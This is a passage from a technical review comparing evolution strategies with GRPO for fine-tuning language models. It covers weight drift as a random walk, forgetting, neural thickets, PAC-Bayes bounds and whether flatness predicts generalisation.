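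Part of their evidence comes from fine-tuning a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on 100 school maths problems. The reward on those problems rose quickly, peaked, and then fell, even though nothing about the training had changed. This happened with both ES and GRPO, and with ES the population size affected when the reward peaked and how far it then fell.

They explain this with a simplified landscape that has 16 sharp directions and 112 directions that are 20 times less curved. Each step pulls the weights toward the peak and adds random noise. The weights quickly approach their best values along the sharp directions, which gives the early gains. Meanwhile, noise builds up along the less curved directions, where the pull toward the peak is weak.

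In their model, if the steps are small, the noise eventually reduces the reward by the same amount in every curved direction, because the weights wander farther in gentler directions but each unit of distance there reduces the reward less. The gentle directions take 20 times as long as the steep ones to reach that amount, but 112 of the 128 directions are gentle, so they eventually account for seven-eighths of the lost reward.

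This mechanism does not depend on a preference for weights that tolerate changes, and GRPO shows the same rise and fall. This suggests that some of what happens in an ES run comes from the shape of the fine-tuning landscape and the noise of the updates, not from the smoothed objective.

Liang and colleagues inferred their hypothesis from the rise and fall, and from tests in which small populations kept finding improvements in Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on three tasks. They didn't measure the curvatures directly. Cognizant, whose lab does much of this work, states the conclusion more firmly in its summary, *Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), saying that larger models have a lower effective curvature dimension and are easier to optimise. Xin Qiu and Risto Miikkulainen co-wrote the Countdown paper, Dailey and colleagues' paper and Liang and colleagues' paper,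 so the three aren't fully independent.

The gap on Sudoku gives a rough lower bound on the number of curved directions. Suppose k directions are equally curved and the rest are flat. An offspring's loss is then a sum of k random terms, and its average is √(k/2) times its standard deviation. Other sources of variation only lower that ratio. If the offspring's average reward is three standard deviations below the centre's, at least 18 directions must be curved, and if it is five below, at least 50. The calculation assumes a reward shaped like a parabola, and it gives no upper limit. Fifty directions out of 7 billion would still be very few, so the Sudoku result is compatible with Liang and colleagues' hypothesis.

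If the hypothesis is right, ES may be able to make a model more tolerant of weight changes in only a limited number of directions. The billions of other directions are already nearly flat, so flattening them further would bring no benefit.

There might also be more ordinary reasons why 30 offspring are enough, or seem necessary. Cho and Han, in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, point out that ES succeeds with a population of one when the reward is a smooth measure of the model's error, but often needs about 30 when each answer is simply right or wrong. Right-or-wrong scores often tie, and a tie carries no information. They also attribute the need for 30 partly to z-scoring. With two offspring, the z-scores are +1 and −1 whenever the scores differ, so a difference of one answer moves the centre as far as a large difference does. When they turned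 z-scoring off, ES improved language models with a population of two on school maths problems and on the TREC dataset. They don't claim that two is always enough, but their result makes the number 30 weaker evidence about the landscape.

### The dispute over neural thickets

Adding noise to a language model's weights before fine-tuning sometimes improves it. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added noise with σ = 0.005 to every weight of Qwen models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, and measured the fraction of noisy copies that beat the original by a given margin. This fraction rose steadily with model size. Small models sat near a local peak in accuracy, so most noise made them worse, while large models had many better copies nearby.

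Gan and Isola scored 500 of these copies on seven tasks in maths, programming, writing and chemistry, and found that the noise that helped most on one task tended to hurt on others. They describe a large pretrained model as surrounded by a thicket of experts. A tiny network trained to continue many kinds of simple curve showed the same effect. An untrained network had no useful copies nearby, and one trained only on straight lines was already near-perfect on them, so noise couldn't help.

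To show that the experts are easy to find, Gan and Isola made up to 5,000 noisy copies of a model, kept the 50 that scored best on a small set of examples, and chose each answer by a vote among them. This method, RandOpt, takes no training steps, yet it mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and ES for the same amount of training computation. Part of the gain came from better formatting of answers, which they say is also true of some of the methods they compared it with.

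If they are right, ES starts in a region where improvements are common, and early offspring can succeed by landing on one. Dailey and colleagues' runs fit this description only at the start. Later, no offspring beats the centre, so the model must have either left that region or become better than the solutions in it.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains but doubt the explanation. They first added noise to only one layer of OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion weights, and recovered much of the improvement on Countdown. They then left all the weights unchanged and gave each "copy" its own fixed random bonus or penalty for every word in the vocabulary, added to the model's scores before it picked the next word. They chose the best 50 copies and let them vote, as before.

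The table shows accuracy in percent on four tasks. The full-weight version searched 5,000 copies, and the version with word bonuses searched 1,000. The fourth column is for a simpler method that samples several answers from the unmodified model and takes the most common one.

| Task | Original model | Weight noise, then voting | Sampling and voting | Word bonuses, then voting | Averaged weights |
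|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 91.7 | 92.1 | 90.7 | 68.4 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 63.3 | 80.7 | 77.7 | 81.3 | 62.0 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 87.5 | 89.8 | 89.4 | 91.9 | 87.6 |
| MBPP (programming) | 64.3 | 76.1 | 74.4 | 73.2 | 66.1 |

Most of the gain on this model therefore comes from producing varied answers and voting on them. Weaker models also needed the selection step, because many of their samples were bad. With equal search budgets, weight noise and word bonuses were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each was better on three of the other six.

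The last column, which matters most for ES, shows a "model soup", a single model made by averaging the weights of several models. The soup barely improved on the original model and was slightly worse on MATH-500. ES also merges its offspring into one model, so any gains it makes over hundreds of steps can't come from simply collecting nearby experts. This fits Dailey and colleagues' account, in which ES accumulates small movements along a slope.

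Dufour and colleagues claim only that the gains from voting don't require useful structure in the weights around a pretrained model, not that such structure is absent. Their language experiments use models with at most 7 billion weights, while Gan and Isola report that the thicket becomes denser in larger models.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, offer a third explanation. They found that adding a constant vector to the signals at each layer, the same for every input, works as well as a standard fine-tuning method on most tasks. They conclude that the pretrained model already has the skill and needs only a shift in the right direction. For nine behaviours, such as answering in a particular language, they measured how much they could change the vector's size and direction before losing half of the benefit. Adding random noise to the weights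 produced experts more often when this range was wide, in 17% of cases in the widest quarter and in none in the narrowest.

So some ways of doing a task tolerate disturbance better than others, and ES could act on that kind of difference. But Gröger and colleagues measured tolerance to changes in a network's internal signals, not its weights, and the correlation was moderate (0.43).

Dufour and colleagues also give a clue about what tolerance of weight noise means in a language model. They compared the words that a noisy copy chose with those predicted by a linear approximation, in which weight noise shifts the model's score for each possible next word. At σ = 0.001, the noise scale in the ES runs, the approximation reproduced about 90% of the changes in the chosen word, but at 0.004 it reproduced less than half.

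For small noise, an answer survives if the right word's lead over its rivals is larger than the shifts the noise causes. A model can achieve this with scores that move less when its weights change, which is what people usually mean by a flat region, or with a wider lead. The study of 72 models supports the importance of this comparison. A ratio of margin to spread, computed on words that each model predicted correctly, had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the amount of weight noise the model tolerated.

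ES could therefore make a language model more tolerant of weight changes just by making it more confident, as the one-weight classifier became when ES increased its weight. RL also tends to make models more confident in answers that earn reward, so a comparison of ES and RL should measure how much of any difference in tolerance comes from confidence alone.

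## How far do evolution strategies move a language model, and what does it forget?

ES moves a language model's weights much farther than RL does, and almost all of that movement is unrelated to the task. In the most detailed comparison, ES moved the weights 87 times as far from their starting point as GRPO did on the first task, while reaching similar accuracy. Researchers disagree about whether this drift makes a model forget what it could already do.

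### Four tasks in a row

In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion weights, on four tasks in sequence: Countdown, competition maths, multiple-choice chemistry questions, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Each task had 200 training problems. ES took 100 steps per task and GRPO took about 80. ES used 30 offspring, σ = 0.0015 and a learning rate α of 0.00075.

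They also trained the model on each task separately. With 100 steps, ES did better than GRPO on three of the four tasks but trailed it by nearly 7 points on chemistry. With 300 steps, ES did better on all four. They estimate that 100 steps of ES used 3.7 times as much computation as GRPO, and 300 steps used 11 times as much.

The table gives the drift during the sequence of four tasks. The third column comes from a formula derived below.

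| After training on | ES drift, measured | ES drift, predicted | GRPO drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 87.3 | 86.8 | 1.00 |
| Maths | 122.8 | 122.8 | 1.15 |
| Chemistry | 150.0 | 150.4 | 1.65 |
| BoolQ | 173.0 | 173.7 | 1.84 |

ES also spread its changes much more widely than GRPO. It changed more than 96% of the weights by over 0.00001, while GRPO changed about 12% by that much. In a typical weight matrix, the stable rank of the changes, which is roughly the number of independent directions they spread over, was about 1,100 for ES and 60 to 103 for GRPO.

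### A random walk through the weights

The size of the ES drift follows almost entirely from the settings. As in the previous section, the random part of each step is about α√(d/N) long, or α/√N in each weight. Suppose the reward is completely flat, so that nothing reverses this movement. The next step uses fresh noise, which in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the last, so the squared lengths add up. After T steps,

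$$\text{drift}\approx\alpha\sqrt{\frac{dT}{N}}$$

For the first task, this is 0.00075 × √(4.02 billion × 100 / 30), or about 87. The formula has no adjustable constant and matches all four measurements to within 1%. Each step is about 8.7 units long, so 100 steps in a straight line would end 870 units from the start, while a random walk of 100 steps ends only about 87 units away.

Hoy and colleagues then ran ES for 500 steps on a single task. The squared drift grew in an almost perfectly straight line, at 96% of the predicted rate for Qwen and 102% for Llama-3.2-3B. GRPO's drift levelled off within about 50 steps.

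Very little of this movement comes from the reward. Z-scoring caps the average movement due to the reward at α per step, or 100 × 0.00075 = 0.075 units over the first task. That is less than a thousandth of the total drift and less than a tenth of the distance GRPO moved.

### Why nothing opposes the drift

If a random step moves the centre in a direction that lowers the reward, offspring on the side nearer the peak score higher in the following steps, and ES moves the centre back. In Hoy and colleagues' model, each step removes a fraction ασλ/σ_R of the displacement, where λ is the curvature in that direction and σ_R is the spread of the offspring's scores.

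If that fraction is 1%, the centre ends up wandering about seven times as far as a single step takes it in that direction, however long training lasts. In a flat direction λ is zero, so there is no pull, and the centre typically wanders 10 times as far as a single step after 100 steps and 100 times as far after 10,000. Gradient descent doesn't move the weights in a flat direction, because the slope there is zero.

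Hoy and colleagues conclude that the model's landscape is almost entirely flat. Their measurements show that hardly any direction is curved enough to slow the walk, but this is a weak test of flatness. If the offspring's scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, a direction needs a curvature of about 90 for its pull to become noticeable over 500 steps. A curvature of 0.00001 in each of the 4 billion directions would leave the walk unchanged. Yet it would lower the offspring's average score by 4.5 percentage points, and a drift of 87 units would lower the centre's score by nearly 4 points. The law could therefore hold even if the offspring score well below the centre late in training.

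A direction can also be flat for the training reward but sharp for another skill. Training on Countdown gives ES no information about whether the model can still answer chemistry questions, so nothing pulls the weights back when that ability gets worse. For skills that the reward doesn't measure, running ES for T steps with N offspring per step has much the same effect as adding random noise to every weight, with a standard deviation of α√(T/N). With the usual choice of α = σ/2 and 30 offspring, this noise reaches σ after 120 steps, which puts the centre as far from the original model as each offspring is from the centre.

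If this is right, how much a model forgets depends on how well its other skills tolerate weight noise. ES does not select for this tolerance, because its objective averages only the training reward over the perturbed weights.

### What the drift does to the model's behaviour

Hoy and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how much each stage of training changed the model's outputs on each task. On the first task, Countdown, ES changed the outputs less than GRPO (0.21 against 0.38), despite moving the weights 87 times as far. On tasks the model wasn't training on, ES usually changed the outputs more. For example, training on maths shifted the chemistry outputs by a median of 0.31 under ES and 0.01 under GRPO.

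Over the whole sequence, the average shift on the other tasks was 0.53 times the shift on the trained task with ES and 0.23 times with GRPO. The ratio for ES had a standard deviation of 0.41 across three random seeds, so the evidence that the two methods differ is weak.

The results on two general tests also conflict. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and IFEval checks whether a model follows precise instructions, such as those on length or format.

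| | Before training | After four tasks, ES | After four tasks, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 77.5 | 73.8 | 78.3 |
| IFEval | 79.7 | 81.9 | 78.4 |

The loss on MMLU is better evidence than the gain on IFEval, because MMLU has 14,042 questions and the ES model's score fell after every task. IFEval has only 541 prompts, so the 2.2-point gain for ES is a difference of 12 prompts, and the 1.3-point loss for GRPO is a difference of seven.

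The model also lost some of what ES had taught it. Its Countdown accuracy averaged 74.5% after the first task and 64.9% after the fourth, though the final figure varied a lot between seeds. With GRPO, accuracy rose slightly, from 69.2% to 70.5%. On Llama-3.2-3B, with one seed, Countdown accuracy fell from 37.4% to 20.3% with ES and rose from 37.8% to 40.3% with GRPO. But training on one task sometimes helped with another. The ES model's chemistry accuracy rose from about 64% to 69% before any chemistry training, while the GRPO model's didn't improve.

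Hoy and colleagues tested whether ES and GRPO had found separate peaks by measuring the accuracy of models whose weights lie on the straight line between the two solutions. Accuracy along the line stayed close to or above a linear interpolation between the accuracies at its two ends, without the drop that a valley between peaks would cause. The two updates are almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.0001.

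GRPO's solution is so close to the original model that moving toward it along this line mostly undoes the ES drift. Performance doesn't drop along the way, so the model can lose part of its ES update and gain part of GRPO's without getting worse at the tasks, but this doesn't show that the whole region between the two solutions is flat.

Another experiment moved trained and untrained models different distances along each method's update. Moving along the ES update lowered MMLU and IFEval scores about as much as moving the same distance in a random direction. Moving along the GRPO update lowered them faster per unit of distance, but GRPO does less damage overall because it barely moves the weights.

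### Severe forgetting or hardly any

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 200 Countdown puzzles and tracked its score on HellaSwag, which asks the model to pick the most sensible continuation of a described scene. With ES, Countdown accuracy was close to its maximum after about 200 steps, but the HellaSwag score kept falling after that, eventually to about 10% below its best value. With GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed stable.

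After 500 steps, ES had drifted about 1,000 times as far as GRPO. Abdi and colleagues attribute the forgetting to these large, dense updates. By the random-walk law, their ES model drifted about 80 units, close to the 87 in the four-task experiment, so most of the difference between the ratios of 1,000 and 87 must come from how far GRPO moved.

Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* that drift does not necessarily cause forgetting. They trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and a fourth model on DeepScaleR, a harder maths collection. The models drifted 41 to 44 times as far under ES as under GRPO, but mostly kept their scores on tasks outside the training set. Averaged over five such tasks, the chance of a single answer being correct changed by 0.0, +1.4 and −0.5 points for the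 three models trained on GSM8K.

Ba and colleagues suggest that the Countdown model forgot because it overfitted its 200 puzzles. But they also used a much smaller learning rate, and under the random-walk law, the typical random change per weight, α√(T/N), is proportional to the learning rate α. The table compares this change in the three studies. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, so two passes in batches of 64 take about 230 steps.

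| Model and training | σ | α | Steps | Typical change per weight | Effect on other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, one task | 0.0015 | 0.00075 | 100 | 0.0014 | MMLU down 0.5 points |
| Qwen3-4B, four tasks | 0.0015 | 0.00075 | 400 | 0.0027 | MMLU down 3.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 500 | 0.0020 | HellaSwag down about 10% |
| Three models, GSM8K | 0.0015 | 0.00025 | 230 | 0.0007 | Between −0.5 and +1.4 points on other tasks |

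The two runs that caused clear forgetting changed each weight by about 0.002 or more. The others changed each weight by 0.0014 or less and caused little forgetting. The choice of model can't explain why the GSM8K runs caused so little forgetting, since one of them also used Qwen2.5-1.5B. The offspring's σ doesn't explain it either, since the runs that changed the weights least and most both used 0.0015.

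This comparison is only suggestive, because the studies used different tests of forgetting. Abdi and colleagues ran a single test on one model trained on one task. Ba and colleagues didn't test on HellaSwag or MMLU.

Overfitting and drift could both contribute to the forgetting. Repeating the Countdown run with 7,500 puzzles instead of 200, while keeping α, the population and the number of steps the same, would help separate them. The drift would be nearly identical, so the model should forget just as much if drift is the cause, and much less if overfitting is. Random directions hurt general skills about as much as ES's direction does, which favours drift, since a random direction isn't fitted to any data.

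Whichever explanation is right, training for longer than necessary worsens forgetting. When Hoy and colleagues used 300 ES steps per task instead of 100, accuracy on earlier tasks fell sharply as the model trained on later ones.

### Does a small part of the update carry the gains?

Ba and colleagues also argue that most of the drift has no effect on the trained skill. They restored the weights that had changed least to their original values and tested the model again.

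On three of the four models, resetting about 78% of the changed weights kept at least 89% of the gain in accuracy. On Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B, resetting about 98% of them removed nearly all of the gain. On the fourth model, Qwen2.5-7B, ES slightly lowered accuracy on GSM8K, so there was no gain to trace to particular weights. Ba and colleagues conclude that a sparse subset of larger changes accounts for the improvement.

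A random walk could produce the same pattern without any special subset of weights. If the changes in all the weights followed one bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.0008, 79% of them would be smaller than 0.001 and 94% smaller than 0.0015. The measured figures for Qwen2.5-1.5B were 79% and 92%.

Keeping only the largest changes would also preserve much of a signal that is spread evenly over all the weights. If the reward pushes a weight slightly upward, that weight is a little more likely to get a large positive change than a large negative one. If the changes follow a bell curve, the largest 21% retain about two-thirds of the signal. That could keep most of the gain if accuracy rises steeply at first and then levels off as the signal grows.

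Repeating the run with a different random seed would be a better test. If particular weights matter for the task, they should change most in both runs. The very largest changes did cluster in normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. These layers had 72 of the 100 largest changes in Llama-3.2-3B and 80 of the 100 largest in the DeepSeek model. Hoy and colleagues also found that these layers depart from the random-walk law, though they hold a tiny share of the weights.

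### Keeping a wider range of correct answers

Forgetting can also mean losing ways of solving a problem. Pass@1 is the chance that a single answer from the model is correct, and Pass@32 is the chance that at least one of 32 answers is correct. A model can improve on Pass@1 and get worse on Pass@32 if training makes it settle on one approach to each problem.

The table gives Ba and colleagues' averages in percent. The first three rows cover six tasks, including GSM8K itself, and the last row covers four sets of competition maths problems.

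| Model | Pass@1: original | GRPO | ES | Pass@32: original | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 | 42.9 | 41.5 | 80.2 | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1 | 47.1 | 45.9 | 78.6 | 77.0 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1 | 61.0 | 59.6 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7 | 52.9 | 49.9 | 77.4 | 78.0 | 78.9 |

GRPO did better than ES on single answers (Pass@1) for every model, and ES did better with 32 attempts (Pass@32). So whether ES preserves more of a model's abilities than GRPO depends on the metric, and Pass@1 is closer to what MMLU and HellaSwag measure.

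GRPO narrows the range of a model's answers because it raises the probability of sampled answers that earn reward, and the model samples its most likely answers most often. The model grows more certain of those answers, and rarer correct answers become harder to reach. In the Qwen2.5-1.5B run, the randomness of the model's word choices on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell substantially under GRPO but changed little under ES. ES therefore didn't make the model much more confident on questions outside the training set, though it may have done so on the training problems. This is some evidence against the idea that ES makes models tolerant of weight noise by making them more confident.

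Ba and colleagues attribute the advantage of ES to the variety of its offspring. Suppose one offspring solves a problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. If each makes one attempt, the probability that at least one succeeds is 0.91, compared with 0.75 for two attempts by a model that succeeds half the time. But the developer deploys only the centre. Ba and colleagues' proof that the centre also has this advantage assumes that its success rates stay close to those of a mixture of the better offspring.

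Part of the result might also have a simpler explanation. ES improved less than GRPO on the trained task in all three GSM8K runs, and a model that has learned less may also have lost less of its original variety. Stopping GRPO when it reaches the same Pass@1 as ES would test this. This explanation couldn't account for ES improving on the original model's Pass@32, but those gains were small, between 0.1 and 1.8 points.

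According to Ba and colleagues, *Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern, in which ES keeps finding correct answers as the number of attempts grows, while RL levels off earlier and can fall behind the original model. Several of the people behind the original Countdown results worked on that paper, but Ba and colleagues are a separate group.

### Limiting the drift

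Raising the population or lowering the learning rate reduces drift, but both take more computation. After T generations with learning rate α and population N, the movement that comes from the reward is proportional to αT, and the drift is proportional to α√(T/N). For a fixed amount of useful movement, the drift is inversely proportional to the square root of the total number of offspring scored, TN, so halving the drift takes four times as many evaluations.

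Gu and colleagues' Hyper-ES instead limits the directions in which the weights can move. It trains ten LoRA adapters, which are sets of small matrices added to the frozen weights, using seven steps of GRPO for each and a different subset of the data. CMA-ES then searches for the best way to combine the ten updates in each layer, which means tuning 960 numbers for a model with half a billion weights. The combined update is bounded because it is a weighted average of the GRPO updates multiplied by a fixed scale, 27 for this model.

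On that model, the final Hyper-ES update had a length of 0.31, compared with 0.06 for ordinary GRPO and 17.2 for CMA-ES applied directly to the adapter's weights. Average accuracy on four arithmetic tests was 57.1% for Hyper-ES, 56.2% for GRPO and 52.8% for direct CMA-ES. When Gu and colleagues replaced the ten GRPO updates with random directions, accuracy fell to 47.6%, so restricting the search to a few directions works only if those directions are useful.

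The Hyper-ES experiments didn't include a comparison with plain ES on all the weights, and they measured drift but not forgetting. Hyper-ES also needs backpropagation to find its directions, and avoiding backpropagation is one of the main attractions of ES. It adds noise only to the numbers that control how the directions are combined, so it no longer favours models that tolerate noise in all their weights. In plain ES, that preference and the drift both come from adding noise to every weight, so it is hard to remove the drift and keep the preference.

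## Does tolerance of weight changes bring better generalisation or less brittleness?

Theory gives some reason to expect tolerant networks to generalise better to examples outside their training set. However, most of the supporting experiments used gradient methods that deliberately look for flat regions, so their results may not carry over to ES. Whether tolerance makes a network less brittle depends on the disturbance. Tolerance of weight noise should help a lot when someone rounds the weights, may help when the physics of a task changes, and gives little protection against an attacker who picks the worst possible input.

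### A limit on the error of a noisy cloud

Suppose a developer trains a network on n examples and gives each answer a loss between 0 and 1. Let L_S be the average loss on the training examples and L_D the average loss on new examples from the same source. PAC-Bayes bounds, which go back to work by David McAllester in 1999, put an upper limit on the average L_D of networks drawn at random from a distribution, rather than on the L_D of a single network.

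The bound uses two distributions over weights. The developer must choose the prior, P, before looking at the training data. Q is the cloud that training produces. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training examples,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta'\sim Q}[L_D(\theta')]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta'\sim Q}[L_S(\theta')]+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}}$$

The KL divergence here compares two distributions over weights, not two sets of output probabilities. It is large when P gave little probability to the networks in Q. Q then depends heavily on the training data, so it can more easily fit patterns that appear in the training set by chance.

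ES fits this bound well because it trains a cloud. If P is a Gaussian of width σ around the starting weights θ₀, and Q is the ES cloud of the same width around θ, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\frac{\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

ES directly minimises the cloud's training loss. The KL term depends on the size of the drift relative to the noise. In a flat region, widening the noise can shrink the KL term without raising the training loss.

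For example, with 1,000 training examples, σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.17 if the weights have moved 1 unit, so the cloud's error on new data is at most 17 percentage points above its training error. If they have moved 10 units, the square root is 1.6, and the bound is useless because the loss can't exceed 1.

*Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) uses this bound to argue that sharpness alone can't control how much a network overfits. For example, ES makes the one-weight classifier from an earlier section more tolerant of noise by increasing its weight, but that also moves it further from the prior, so the bound doesn't necessarily improve.

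The guarantee also covers networks trained without ES. According to *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017), the bound holds for any prior, any distribution of noise and any method of choosing the weights. A developer could train a network with SGD, add noise afterwards and apply the same bound. ES differs only in directly lowering the average training loss of the noisy weights.

### Language models drift too far for the bound

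When ES fine-tunes a language model, the natural prior is a Gaussian centred on the pretrained weights. On the first of the four tasks that Hoy and colleagues trained, ES moved the weights 87.3 units, with σ = 0.0015 and 200 training problems. This gives a KL divergence of about 1.7 billion, which makes the square-root term in the bound about 2,000. GRPO moved the weights only 1.00 unit, so the same noise around its final weights gives a term of about 24. The loss can't exceed 1, so neither bound is informative, though GRPO's is much closer to being so.

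Wider noise doesn't fix this, because most people set the learning rate to half of σ, and the drift then grows in proportion to the noise. Putting the random-walk formula for drift into the KL divergence makes σ cancel:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\approx\frac{dT}{8N}$$

With 4 billion weights, 100 steps and 30 offspring, the developer would need about 850 million training problems to bring the square root below 1.

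If the bound is useless, this argument can't explain why a language model fine-tuned with ES works on new problems, but that doesn't mean the model overfits. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy got informative bounds for networks with many more weights than training examples, but they adjusted the cloud, including its width along each weight, to make the bound as small as possible, which ES with fixed noise doesn't do.

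### From the cloud to the centre

The bound limits the average loss over the cloud of perturbed weights, but the developer deploys the weights at its centre. To apply the bound to those weights, Foret and colleagues' paper on SAM, *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020), assumes that adding Gaussian noise to the weights doesn't lower the test error. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) makes a similar assumption and notes that it should hold in practice for the final solution but not for every possible set of weights.

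The assumption fails for the two close peaks described earlier, where the average offspring outscored the centre. It seems more likely to hold for language models late in training, since Dailey and colleagues found that nearly all the offspring score below the centre on the training problems. If the same is true on new problems, the bound also holds for the centre, but only loosely, because it limits the offspring's error, which is larger than the centre's.

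The best level of training noise may also be higher than the level a network's weights will receive later. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) studies networks whose weights receive Gaussian noise after training, and derives a PAC-Bayes generalisation bound that can be tighter when the training noise is wider than the later noise. If this also holds when there is no later noise, training with noise could help the unperturbed centre generalise too.

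### Does flatness predict generalisation?

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1997 that flat minima generalise better, and Keskar and colleagues revived the idea with their work on batch sizes. The strongest support came in 2019, when Yiding Jiang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks and compared over 40 quantities that might predict how well a network generalises. Measures based on sharpness and PAC-Bayes were among the best predictors.

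Later comparisons were less favourable. In 2020, Dziugaite and colleagues tested whether such measures predict generalisation well in every experimental setting, not just on average, and found none that did. In 2023, Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues tested versions of sharpness that allow for the rescaling problem, on image classifiers trained from scratch and on fine-tuned transformers. These measures correlated poorly with generalisation and instead tracked training settings such as the learning rate, which helped generalisation in some cases and hurt it in others. In several cases, the sharper networks did better on data from a different source, the kind of change that exposes brittleness.

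SAM provides better evidence than a correlation because it changes the training method and often improves accuracy on new data. But its success may not come from flatness alone. In 2023, Kaiyue Wen, Zhiyuan Li and Tengyu Ma analysed small networks in which some of the flattest solutions generalise badly, yet methods that minimise sharpness found solutions that generalise well.

Researchers haven't settled the question. *Rényi Sharpness* introduces another measure, and its title claims a strong correlation with generalisation. The rescaling argument that Xu and colleagues extended in 2026 still counts against plain sharpness. Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest that the right measure depends heavily on the data. That is a problem for ES, which penalises total curvature whether or not it is the right measure for the task.

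### Does a sharpness step help ES?

Zhishen Sun and colleagues make the opposite claim about ES from the one Lehman and colleagues made. In *ESSAM*, they say that plain ES tends to push language models toward sharp minima and that this explains its weaker results on GSM8K. Each step of their method scores two populations:

1. It scores a population around the centre, as ES does.
2. It uses those scores to move the centre a short distance in the direction that lowers the reward.
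3. It scores a new population around that worse point and computes the usual ES update there.
4. It applies that update to the original centre.

The table gives accuracy in percent on the GSM8K test.

| Model | Before training | ES | ESSAM | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B weights | 46.47 | 52.46 | 54.06 | 54.24 |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B | 73.77 | 75.97 | 78.92 | 78.39 |
| Qwen-2.5, 3B | 84.84 | 86.66 | 87.71 | 87.34 |
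| Qwen-2.5, 7B | 90.52 | 90.98 | 92.57 | 93.02 |
| Llama-3.2, 1B | 39.04 | 57.24 | 61.79 | 62.32 |
| Llama-3.2, 3B | 74.60 | 80.97 | 83.93 | 84.00 |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 81.73 | 87.54 | 88.93 | 89.08 |
| Average | 70.14 | 75.97 | 78.27 | 78.34 |

ESSAM beat ES on all seven models, by 1.1 to 4.6 points, and nearly matched GRPO on average. But Sun and colleagues inferred sharpness from the test scores without measuring it. ESSAM also often reached a higher reward on the training problems, and it reached ES's final reward much earlier in training. Better training may therefore explain its higher test scores, whether or not its solutions were flatter.

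The size of the extra move also makes the explanation doubtful. In the pseudocode, with 40 offspring, the move toward lower reward changes a typical weight by about 0.000016, roughly 1% of the noise added to the offspring. SAM is meant to move along the slope, but an estimate of the slope from 40 offspring points in an almost entirely random direction. For a model with 7 billion weights, the move is about 1.3 units long, and only about 0.0001 of that lies along the slope. The second population is therefore almost in the same place as the first, so its update should be nearly an ordinary ES update.

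One equation in the paper also divides the move by σ, which would make it about seven times as large as the noise. A move that large would probably ruin the model, so Sun and colleagues probably ran the version in the pseudocode. In that case it is unclear why ESSAM did better. To test directly whether ESSAM's solutions tolerate weight changes better, one could add the same noise to the final ES and ESSAM models and compare how much accuracy each loses.

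### Transfer from one set of maths problems to others

Qiu and colleagues tested generalisation more directly. They used ES to fine-tune Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the harder problems in the MATH dataset, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They then tested the model on 500 held-out MATH problems, OlympiadBench, Minerva's quantitative problems, and problems from two American contests, the AMC and the 2024 AIME.

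ES improved the model on all five benchmarks, including the four that don't come from MATH. Qiu and colleagues judged ES competitive with three published models that other groups had trained with PPO, GRPO and a variant of GRPO. So the gains from ES weren't specific to the training problems, but the same is true of RL.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Qiu and colleagues had no separate validation set, so they used the benchmark scores to choose which saved versions of the ES model to report, which tends to favour ES. The PPO model was also trained on a different dataset, so some of the difference between the two models may come from the data.

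ES also generalised from small training sets on puzzles. After training on 800 Sudoku grids of size 4 × 4, a Qwen model with 3 billion weights solved 66.5% of 200 new grids, up from about 2%. (The paper's summary table gives 69.5%.) ES therefore doesn't just memorise its training problems, but Qiu and colleagues didn't measure tolerance of weight noise, so we can't tell whether it is the reason.

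### Changed physics and disturbed actions

Lehman and colleagues speculated that policies in robust regions might also tolerate noise in the environment or new opponents in self-play, but left both questions open. The closest later evidence comes from a gradient method. In *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Lee and Yoon (2025) trained simulated robots using PPO combined with SAM.

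They also tried to prove a link. They call a policy's reward E-flat if changing the weights by any amount up to length E leaves the expected reward unchanged. They call the policy Δ-robust if disturbing its actions by up to Δ leaves the expected reward unchanged. They then show that an E-flat policy is Δ-robust for some Δ with

$$\Delta\le\|J\|\,E+O(E^2)$$

J is a table of how fast each action changes with each weight. A weight change ε shifts the actions by about Jε, so if the weight change doesn't lower the reward much, that shift in actions doesn't either.

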